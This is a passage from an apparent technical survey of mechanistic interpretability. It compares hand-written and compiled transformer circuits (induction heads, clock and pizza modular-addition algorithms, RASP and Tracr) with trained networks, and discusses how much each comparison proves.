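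In one layer, attention at the final position is a weighted average in which each token contributes a separate term, so Alice can add up the terms for her bits and send Bob the totals. Bob can then add the terms for the markers and finish the calculation. The length of Alice's message is proportional to the number of heads times the vector dimension times the bits of precision. That product must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. The proof holds for any processing after the attention layer, so a bigger MLP would not help.

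A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows as the logarithm of the sequence length. Sanford and colleagues credit an explicit two-layer construction, with one head per layer, to Bietti and colleagues' *Birth of a Transformer* (2023). These results show what the architecture can compute, the weakest of the three claims a hand-written network can support.

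### Matching by position

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a transformer can also continue patterns by a method often called pointer arithmetic. A first-layer head finds earlier copies of the current token and records their positions. The induction head then adds one to each position and attends there.

In "start A B C A", the first-layer head at the final A gives half its attention to the A at position 2 and half to the A at its own position, 5. Adding one gives positions 3 and 6, but the transformer can't attend to position 6 because it is in the future. If the query matrix multiplies by 20, position 3 scores 10 and B again receives 0.9998 of the attention.

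The two circuits agree on this sequence but store different information. In the previous-token version, B's vector encodes that A came before it. In the pointer version, B's vector contains nothing about A, and the final A's vector contains the position of the earlier A. Text with many repeats can also distinguish them, because after nine earlier copies of A, the pointer circuit has to divide its attention ten ways, and each correct position scores 2 instead of 10.

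Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's score. Both circuits meet this definition, so a researcher has to examine the earlier heads to know which one a trained model contains. *Tooling and Automation*, a list of open problems in interpretability, includes finding an automatic way to do this. The pointer method requires positions to be stored in the residual stream. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied did not store them there, and neither do models with rotary position embeddings, described below.

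### Tests on small trained models

To compare trained heads with the previous-token account, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the weights together to get two token-by-token matrices for each head. One gives the score between a current token and a predecessor. The other gives how attending to a token changes every token's output score. In the hand-written circuit with s = 10, both matrices are 10·I, so each token matches and copies only itself, and every eigenvalue is 10. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the trained induction heads, the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive.

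The eigenvalue test supports the account but allows exceptions, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some tokens that it should copy. Elhage and colleagues found a bug in the code behind one of their diagrams. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also use a head, absent from the simple circuit, that attends to the last several tokens.

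Ablation tests how much a head matters by removing it and measuring how much worse the model performs. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations and measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning. They considered the evidence only suggestive for small models with MLP layers, and did not run ablations on their full-scale models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied a small model that solved a copying task with 99.99% accuracy. Cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output, while leaving the second layer's inputs intact, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points. The first-layer heads therefore helped only through the second layer, as expected in an induction circuit.

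Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came closer to a splice-in test in a replication published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It replaced a trained head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the performance lost by deleting the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and the start token recovered about 65%, and matches of two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points. But the experiment kept the trained value and output weights, so it tested only where the heads attend.

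Redwood's *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the inputs to the induction heads in a model with two layers of eight heads. On tokens where induction should help, the model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received unrelated text. The researchers then kept only the inputs that the simple circuit requires, and measured how much of the 0.053 difference this recovered:

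| Inputs kept | Loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Values from the token alone | 90% |
| Keys from the previous-token head alone | 79% |
| Queries from the current token alone | 51% |
| All three restrictions together | 35% |

Letting the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens, and including first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token, raised the share recovered to 86%. The simple circuit is therefore a poor description of this model's induction heads, although it gets their purpose right. A hand-written replacement might recover more than 35%, because its author could choose weights that do not depend on the missing inputs.

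Trained models also spread the circuit across more heads than it needs. The two-layer model in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) has two previous-token heads, a current-token head and two induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that some induction heads in Pythia 160M, a small open language model, grew stronger as others weakened. The effect of deleting one of several such heads may therefore understate its normal contribution.

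### Soft matching

The Redwood researchers treat partial matches as something missing from the simple circuit. D'Angelo and colleagues explain why a trained head would use them. They generated sequences from an alphabet of five symbols, in which each symbol depended on the previous two. The rules were random and new for every sequence, so a network had to infer them from the sequence itself. Exact matches of two symbols are rare in a short sequence, so a head that counts only those has little evidence about the rules.

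They wrote out every weight of a two-layer network for this task. Its first layer has one head to copy the previous symbol and another to copy the one before that. The second layer gives each earlier position an attention weight proportional to

exp(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂)

where m₁ is 1 if the most recent symbols match and 0 otherwise, and m₂ does the same for the older symbols. When β₁ and β₂ are large, only full matches count. At moderate values partial matches contribute too. The start token holds an even mixture of all the symbols, so attention to it gives some probability to symbols that have not yet followed the current context.

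D'Angelo and colleagues compared this network with a trained network of the same simplified architecture and a trained standard two-layer transformer with an MLP. In the version of the task where contexts ending in the same symbol had similar rules, an optimiser set β₁ and β₂ in the hand-written network, and every other weight stayed as written. All three networks predicted about equally well, and better than classical methods that add a fixed amount to each count.

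They also compared the networks' internals. Both trained networks copied symbols in the first layer and spread attention over full and partial matches in the second. In the trained network with the simplified architecture, the second-layer weight matrix had the predicted block pattern, with a larger β₁ than β₂, which makes sense because the most recent symbol was the better guide to the rule. The shared attention patterns and weights are good evidence that the mechanisms match, though on a task with five symbols and no natural language. They are also a reason not to treat every soft attention pattern as a failed exact match.

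### A circuit written into a 127-million-parameter model

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, wrote an induction circuit into a much larger network, which had 12 layers of 12 heads each and ordinary MLP layers. They first trained a model, the donor, on 100 million words of English and measured how its induction circuit worked. They then wrote a circuit with the same steps into a randomly initialised model without copying any of the donor's weights.

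The written circuit needed parts that the five-token example lacks. This model uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the position, so there is no position block for a head to read. A previous-token head needs a query and key that are the same at every position before rotation, so that its score depends only on distance. In the donor, the first MLP layer supplied the necessary constant. When Fittschen and colleagues set that layer's output to zero, one previous-token head's attention to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.03.

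With a constant query and key, the score at distance Δ is

ℓ(Δ) = Σₚ Aₚ cos(θₚΔ − φₚ)

where pair p rotates by θₚ per position, and the weights determine the strength Aₚ and the offset φₚ. For the fast-rotating pairs, Fittschen and colleagues set φₚ = θₚ, which puts the peak at a distance of 1. The slow pairs hardly change over short distances, so they can subtract an almost constant amount, equal to the fast pairs' total at distance 2. The score is then positive at distance 1, about zero at distance 2 and negative beyond. The donor uses the same division of labour.

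| Measurement | Trained donor | Written circuit, before training |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of three first-layer heads to the current token | 1.00, 0.66, 0.59 | 0.81, 0.45, 0.46 |
| Constant as a share of the first MLP's output | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Attention of two previous-token heads to the preceding token | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.99 |
| Attention of one induction head to the right token | 0.70 | 0.81 |

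All four written induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 before any training, compared with about 0.006 in a random model. The researchers then trained models from different starting points on 30 million words of English and measured their perplexity (lower is better). The model that started with the written circuit reached 70.5. A model that started from the donor's weights, with new token vectors, reached 70.9, and one that started from random weights reached 88.4.

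The match in perplexity came after training had changed all the weights, so it shows only that the written circuit is as good a starting point as the donor, at one training budget. The measurements taken before training are more direct evidence that the explanation is right. A splice-in test would put the written heads into the finished donor and measure its predictions without more training. The work is also less independent of the original network than the curve detectors were, because Fittschen and colleagues placed the heads where the donor had them and matched statistics of its neurons.

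### Beyond exact copying

The hand-written circuit copies exact repeats of single tokens. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passes the random-token test for induction and also attends to the corresponding word in another language when the model translates a sentence. Another head that passes the test matches lines of text that follow the same template, and puts about 65% of its attention on the right ones. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes heads that copy tokens from "concept induction heads" that copy the meaning of a whole word.

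Larger models also use more than induction heads. When *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on an artificial prediction task, but a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that in small open models, removing the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head had about as much effect as removing the head, or more.

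Approximate matching is hard to write by hand because of the token vectors. In the five-token circuit, two different tokens always score zero against each other. For "cat" to match the French "chat", their vectors must be similar, and so must those of every other pair of words the head should treat as alike. The weights of the two heads could stay almost as simple, but the writer would also have to supply a large table of facts about words, the kind of detail that Lillicrap and Kording expected to be hard to describe briefly.

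## Modular addition and the problem of several algorithms

Modular addition, written (a + b) mod p, means adding two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. A clock does this with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. There are only p² possible pairs of inputs, so a researcher can test a network on all of them.

Researchers became interested in modular addition because of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, starts to answer new ones correctly. They wanted to know what such a network had learned, and found that two networks can get every sum right and still combine the numbers differently.

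### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also answered almost all the remaining sums correctly.

The network arranges the numbers around a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then adds the angles for a and b using two identities from trigonometry:

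cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The output layer compares the resulting angle with the angle of every possible answer c. The score for c, or logit, is proportional to

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, so that the right answer is 2. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, which puts 3 at 154.3° and 6 at 308.6°. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum. That is the point at 102.9°, where 2 sits. The scores are:

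| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer, but the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score almost as high. Adding a second frequency, k = 2, lowers their scores because it places neighbours twice as far apart on the circle. The scores are even closer for p = 113, where the neighbours would score 0.998 at k = 1. The trained network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

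Nanda and colleagues did not write a network by hand, but they replaced parts of the trained one with formulas, which is close to a splice-in test:

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Formulas in sines and cosines replace 433 of the 512 neurons | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A weighted sum of five cosines replaces the scores | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| MLP output keeps only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
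| MLP output loses those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. The formula for the scores explains 95% of their variance and works better than the scores themselves, which suggests that much of the remaining variance is noise left over from training. Nanda and colleagues took the form of each formula from their explanation but fitted the coefficients to the trained network, so the replacements are not independent of it.

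### Weights from a formula

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote out a full set of weights. The network is simpler than a transformer. It has one hidden layer and no biases, and its neurons square their total instead of applying a ReLU. A neuron with frequency k has these weights:

- from the first number, n: cos(2πkn/p + φ₁)
- from the second number, m: cos(2πkm/p + φ₂)
- to the answer, q: cos(2πkq/p + φ₃)

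The phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ shift the three waves, and each neuron has its own set. If A and B are the angles in the first two lines, the neuron computes

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Only cos(A + B) depends on the sum of the two numbers. Multiplying it by the output weight produces, among other things, a wave of the form cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃). Gromov picks the phases at random but requires that φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. The phases then drop out of this wave, so the waves from different neurons reinforce one another at the right answer. All the other terms keep a random phase and mostly cancel when there are many neurons. The solution is therefore approximate and becomes more accurate as the hidden layer gets wider.

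Gromov compared these weights with those of trained networks of the same design. The trained weights were periodic with the frequencies in the formula, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, although training did not impose this condition. This is much better evidence that the networks use the same mechanism than equal accuracy would be, because the formula predicted a relation among individual weights that could easily have failed to hold in the trained networks.

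The formula still does not fully match trained networks. They reach perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, because the optimiser adjusts the phases to cancel the unwanted waves better than random phases do. For p = 97, faint traces of those waves remained in the hand-written network's scores but not in the trained network's. The formula explains why such a network can add, but not how training achieves this with fewer neurons. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extended the comparison to sums of more than two numbers and again found trained weights qualitatively similar to the formula.

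Gromov also trained networks to multiply modulo p, but could not find a formula for their weights. Other researchers found that such networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a different and less readable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the weights looked more complicated than they were because researchers had looked for waves across the numbers in their usual order, instead of ordering them by discrete logarithm. The networks use these logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. For p = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵ (mod 7). To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents 2 and 3 to get 5, and 3⁵ is 5 (mod 7). Gromov's formula for addition then works for multiplying non-zero numbers if the exponents replace the numbers and p − 1 replaces p.

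### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the angle-adding method the clock algorithm and describe another algorithm that some trained networks use instead. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo p = 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight.

Constant attention matters because the clock algorithm needs products such as cos x cos y. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that ordinary attention can compute these products by multiplying parts of the two numbers' vectors. With constant attention, the network can only add the two vectors before they reach the MLP.

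Half the sum of two vectors is the point midway between them. With p = 7 and k = 1, the midpoint of 3 and 6 is at 231.4° and only 0.22 from the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is the point for 1, at 51.4° and a distance of 1 from the centre. Both pairs add up to 2 modulo 7, and their midpoints lie on opposite sides of the centre, on the same line through it. Every answer has a line like this, and the regions around the lines are shaped like slices of pizza. Doubling a midpoint's angle gives the answer's angle on the circle. In this example, 2 × 51.4° is about 102.9°, and 2 × 231.4° is the same angle plus a full turn.

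Doubling the angle doesn't change the distance from the centre, so the scores carry an extra factor:

Σₖ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

With k = 1, the factor is 1 for (1, 1) and 0.22 for (3, 6):

| Pair | Clock: score for 2 | Clock: best wrong answer | Pizza: score for 2 | Pizza: best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| (3, 6) | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

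The two algorithms can be told apart by their confidence but not by their accuracy. Both give the right answer to both sums, but the clock algorithm is equally confident about the two pairs, while the pizza algorithm is more confident about one than the other.

Zhong and colleagues also worked out a small pizza circuit by hand. It uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, where t is the midpoint's angle. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, and the circuit needs four absolute values per frequency, so it uses eight neurons per frequency. With p = 7 and k = 1, the eight neurons compute all 49 sums correctly.

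### Telling them apart in trained networks

Zhong and colleagues used several tests to show that their constant-attention network used the pizza algorithm. In one, they kept a single circle of the network's number vectors at a time and compared the resulting scores with the pizza and clock formulas. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed like a good fit.

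Another test slightly changes the vector for a, separately makes the same change to the vector for b, and compares the effects. A pizza network adds the vectors first, so the two effects should be equal. In a clock network, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other vector, so the effects should usually differ. On a scale where 100% means the effects have identical directions, their similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

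When only one circle was kept, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 33%, and to zero for some values of a − b, where the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91%, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency need not be opposite at another. For 3 and 6 with p = 7, the factor is 0.22 at k = 1 but 0.90 at k = 2. The clock network got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

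Which algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. When Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions, networks with little ordinary attention learned the pizza algorithm and networks with a lot learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock algorithm. Some networks may use both algorithms, at different frequencies.

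Many networks fit neither the clock nor the pizza description. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% of those with four arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. A hand-written clock or pizza network gives the same answers as all of these networks, but matches the mechanism of a minority of them at most.

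### One family or two

Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but they had not explained how its neurons do so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses this question and describes the MLP as performing numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of many thin strips.

With one frequency, if the midpoint is at angle t and distance r, a neuron with preferred angle u outputs r·ReLU(cos(t − u)). If the output weights are cos 2u and the preferred angles are spread evenly around the circle, the weighted outputs add up to approximately a constant times r·cos 2t. The approximation improves with more neurons. The eight-neuron circuit is a coarse version of this sum, with preferred angles 45° apart. The hand-worked circuit can therefore share a method with a trained pizza network despite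 having far fewer neurons.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out a single abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the theorem, a number's remainders for several suitable divisors can identify it uniquely within a certain range. In the approximate version, each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and only the right answer fits every frequency. In the example with p = 7, the frequency k = 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and k = 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 gets a positive score from both.

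This reconciles the two accounts at one level. Clock and pizza networks both combine contributions from several frequencies to choose the answer, and the extra factor in the pizza algorithm changes the size of a contribution but not which answer it favours. The networks still differ in how they compute each contribution, and Zhong and colleagues' measurements of that difference remain valid. A researcher who offers a hand-written clock network as an explanation therefore has to say which claim it supports. The clock network also represents a pizza network correctly if the claim is only that the network combines contributions from several frequencies, but not if the claim is that it multiplies the two inputs together.

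### A perfect match with the wrong target

In all this work, the researchers chose a task with a neat mathematical structure. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, suspected that such choices made interpretability look easier than it is, and in February 2023 he published two challenges with tasks that the solvers could not choose. For the second, he invented a rule that labels each of the 113 × 113 pairs of numbers (x, y) as 0 or 1, and trained a one-layer transformer on about half of the pairs. The rule adds and subtracts points according to three inequalities and the remainder when a power of x is divided by 8. Solvers had to recover the rule from the network and explain how the network worked.

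Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, submitted the solution that Casper accepted. They argued that the network had memorised the shapes of the labelled regions in compressed form instead of learning the rule. In their account, it stored the shapes as two filters over the pairs and output 1 when a pair passed both. Causal scrubbing supported this explanation. With every swap that the explanation allowed, the network still labelled 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.6% normally. Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk", because nobody had recovered the rule. He took the result as a warning against expecting trained networks to contain neat programs like the one for modular addition.

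Goldstein (2023), in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, tested a different hypothesis by writing weights: that the network stores, for each value of x, the values of y at which the label changes. For x = 40, the label changes from 0 to 1 between y = 64 and y = 65, so the hand-written network stores 64.5, and one neuron computes ReLU(y − 64.5), which is positive when y is 65 or more. Two attention heads bring the numbers for x and y together, and 26 neurons do the comparisons. A short program set the weights from the labelling rule, which Casper had by then made public. The original hypothesis gave wrong labels for some pairs, so Goldstein had to distinguish boundaries next to the edge of the grid from boundaries next to another boundary. The finished network labelled every pair correctly.

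The hand-written network labels all 12,769 pairs correctly, but the trained transformer gets about 180 of them wrong, so the two networks disagree on those pairs. The hand-written network matches the labelling rule, which proves only that the architecture can compute that rule.

Goldstein also compared the networks' internals by training a linear classifier to predict each network's output from its residual stream after the attention layer. The classifier was right 85.2% of the time for the trained network and 75.5% for the hand-written one, which made Goldstein slightly less confident in the hypothesis. Moving some of the subtractions into the hand-written network's attention layer raised its figure to 84.0%, which showed how much the result depends on details that the hypothesis had left open. Goldstein later acknowledged that no other analysis had independently validated the hypotheses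 about the trained network.

The two explanations may be less opposed than they seem. Each of Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's filters adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y and compares the total with a threshold. If the second number rises steadily with y, the filter amounts to a separate cutoff in y for each x, as in Goldstein's account. The two explanations still differ on how many cutoffs the network uses and on whether attention does anything important.

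### Many explanations for one network

Clock and pizza networks are different, so enough measurement can tell them apart. It would be more troubling if a single network fit several explanations equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

One of their networks computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They counted 85 circuits inside it that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is deleted. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. A neuron can have more than one interpretation because its output is a number, and the gate it matches depends on which numbers count as "on". If a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one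 of them is 1, and 2 when both are, it is an OR gate if "on" means above 0.5 and an AND gate if "on" means above 1.5. The neurons after it rule out some of these interpretations, but not all.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that behave like each algorithm's intermediate steps when their values are replaced with those from other inputs. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and the search found 159 ways of locating them in the network.

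The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can do such a count for a large language model, which is much bigger and trained on many more tasks.

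Some of these explanations differ only in which redundant neurons they include, so the totals overstate the disagreement. But the two algorithms do conflict, and preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out.

### Replies to non-uniqueness

Researchers often respond by relying on causal interventions, in which they change part of the network and observe the effect. All 159 results had passed an intervention test, so this is not enough by itself. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that deleting or changing a component can show that it matters without showing what it does. They recommend choosing interventions for which the rival explanations predict different results. Zhong and colleagues did this when they kept one circle at a time, because only the pizza algorithm should then fail at particular values of a − b.

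Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network's state and to give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out. Hand-written weights help meet such criteria because they predict each activation as a number, whereas a logic-gate reading predicts only on or off. Gromov's formula made a numerical prediction about the phases, while the vaguer statement that the network "uses waves" would have fit almost any phases.

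The other reply is that an explanation need not be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, start from different basic quantities but give the same experimental predictions. On this pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss sympathetically, several explanations of a network are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network's behavior.

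That standard still rules out some explanations, depending on what someone wants to predict. The clock formula predicts every answer of a pizza network correctly, so it is good enough for someone who only needs the answers. But it does not reliably predict which answers a small disturbance would change. In the single-frequency example, raising a wrong answer's score by 0.1 would make the pizza network get 3 + 6 wrong but not 1 + 1, while the clock formula predicts that both would stay correct.

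## Programs compiled into transformers with RASP and Tracr

Researchers could disagree about how trained networks do modular addition because nobody had a record of what the networks had learned. Compiled transformers come with such a record, because a person writes the program and a compiler turns it into a complete set of weights by fixed rules, without data or an optimiser.

### RASP

Most of these compilers build on RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. A RASP program manipulates sequence operations, or s-ops. An s-op takes the input and returns a sequence of the same length, with one value for each position. The language supplies two basic ones: `tokens` returns the input itself, and `indices` returns the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The programmer builds the rest with a few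 instructions, which correspond to parts of the transformer:

| RASP | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| S-op | Holds one value for each position | Part of the residual stream |
| Elementwise function | Computes a new value at each position from the values already there | MLP layer |
| Select | Compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition | Attention pattern, from the queries and keys |
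| Aggregate | Averages an s-op's values over the marked positions | Values and output of an attention head |

This program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line is an elementwise function that gives 1 for every "x" and 0 for any other token. The second marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the ones and zeros over the marked positions. On the input "x a c x", the results are:

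| Position | Token | `is_x` | Marked positions | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

RASP is meant to exclude anything a transformer could not do. Only `aggregate` can move information between positions, and `select` compares only two positions at a time. The number of times a program repeats a step also can't depend on the input, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues could use a program that obeys these rules to work out how many layers and heads are enough for a task. Their compiler produced this layout but not the weights.

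"Thinking Like Transformers" compared the layouts of RASP programs with trained networks. For each of eight tasks, the researchers trained four transformers of the size the program called for, and the best of the four got between 96% and 100% of test cases right. Removing a layer cut the average accuracy on reversing a sequence from 99.9% to 23.1%, but on sorting it fell only from 99.8% to 99.0%. The smaller sorting network appeared to take advantage of the limited alphabet by counting each token and building the sorted list from the counts. The program's layout is therefore an upper limit on what the task needs, and a trained network may find a method that needs fewer layers.

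The attention patterns are better evidence about how the trained networks work. In a network trained to count repeats of each token, the attention closely resembled the program's. In the reversing network, the second-layer head attended to the opposite end of the sequence, as in the program. The first-layer head favoured the last position, whereas the program attends evenly to the whole sequence to find its length. Weiss and colleagues made these comparisons by eye, and attention patterns alone do not show what the MLP layers compute.

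### Tracr, step by step

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, went on to produce the weights. Their compiler works in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph. In the example, an arrow leads from `tokens` to `is_x`, and further arrows lead from `is_x` and `indices` to `frac_prevs`.
2. It lists the values that each s-op could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum length are.
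3. It turns each node of the graph into a piece of network. Elementwise functions become MLPs, and select and aggregate together become an attention head.
4. It assigns the pieces to layers so that each piece comes after those it depends on.
5. It gives every s-op its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to the others, and reserves that space in all layers.
6. It merges pieces that share a layer and writes out the weight matrices.

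A subspace here is a block of entries in the vector, like the token, position and predecessor blocks of the hand-written induction circuit. The residual stream for the example has 14 entries. Twelve hold the input, including a constant 1, and `is_x` and `frac_prevs` take one each. The first MLP layer writes `is_x` and the second attention layer writes `frac_prevs`. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing, and are there only because attention and MLP layers have to alternate.

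Tracr makes attention compute a plain average by giving marked positions a score of 100, unmarked ones 0, and the required start token 50. At "c", three positions tie at 100, so each gets a third of the attention and the rest get practically none. The head averages their values, 1, 0 and 0, and writes 1/3. If a program marks no position, the start token has the highest score and gets nearly all the attention, much as it does in trained induction heads.

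A head can count if the start token's score is raised to 100, which ties it with the positions the program marks. If there are w marked positions, the start token receives 1/(1 + w) of the attention. The head copies a 1 from the start token and a 0 from everywhere else, so it outputs that fraction, and the next MLP layer converts it to w. Tracr's sorting program uses this to count how many numbers are smaller than each one, which determines that number's place in the sorted list.

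Writing actual weights also showed that RASP allows an operation Tracr cannot compile, which is joining two select conditions with "or". Adding the scores for the two conditions gives 2 where both hold and 1 where only one does. Scaling turns these into 200 and 100, so positions that meet only one condition get almost no attention, although "or" should treat them the same as positions that meet both. Lindner and colleagues proved that, except in special cases, no other way of combining the two conditions in one head works either. The programmer has to store pairs of values as a single variable first, which takes many more dimensions.

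### Compressing a compiled network

Reserving a separate subspace for each variable is wasteful, and trained networks don't do it. Lindner and colleagues therefore tried to compress compiled models into smaller residual streams. They applied a single matrix W wherever a layer wrote to the stream and its transpose wherever a layer read from it, and trained only W. The loss penalised errors in the final output and differences between each layer's output and that of the original model, so that the compressed network would keep the same computation.

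This worked for the fraction program, where the model performed about as well with six dimensions as with the original 14. In an eight-dimensional version, W gave mostly separate directions to the variables that matter, dropped the entries for "a", "b" and "c", and let the position entries overlap. `is_x` and the input entry for "x", which carry nearly the same information, partly overlapped. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, did not single out the useful variables in this way.

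The compressed model of the sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The compiled model stored each number's target position as a one-hot block, with one entry per position, while the compressed model seemed to store it as the size of a single number. Training had changed an intermediate step even though only one matrix could vary and the loss discouraged such changes. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback because the program no longer describes the network exactly. Since the original mechanism is known for certain, the result is also a well-controlled example of a model that matches another's behaviour without fully matching its mechanism.

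### Grading the tools

Researchers wrote the curve detectors to test an explanation of a trained network. Tracr starts with an explanation and compiles it into weights, so there is no trained network to test it against. Compiling the fraction program proves that a transformer can compute the fraction, which is the weakest of the three claims. By contrast, work such as *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovers RASP programs from trained transformers, and those programs can describe the networks incorrectly.

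Compiled transformers are mainly used to test interpretability tools. A researcher applies a tool to the weights and compares its output with the known program. Lindner and colleagues report that Arthur Conmy and others soon used Tracr models this way to evaluate ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which finds circuits by changing the connections inside a network and checking which ones affect the output. Lindner and colleagues also suggested compiling individual components and putting them into trained models, which would be a splice-in test, but their compiler produces only whole networks.

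A fair test needs many programs, and RASP is awkward to write. For *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) chose 121 simple tasks and asked a version of GPT-4 to write programs for them in RASP. It got 49 right, and they wrote the rest by hand. They ran each program and its compiled transformer on 1,000 inputs and compared the outputs with those of an ordinary Python function. Most programs use three to ten RASP functions, though the longest uses 43. The largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

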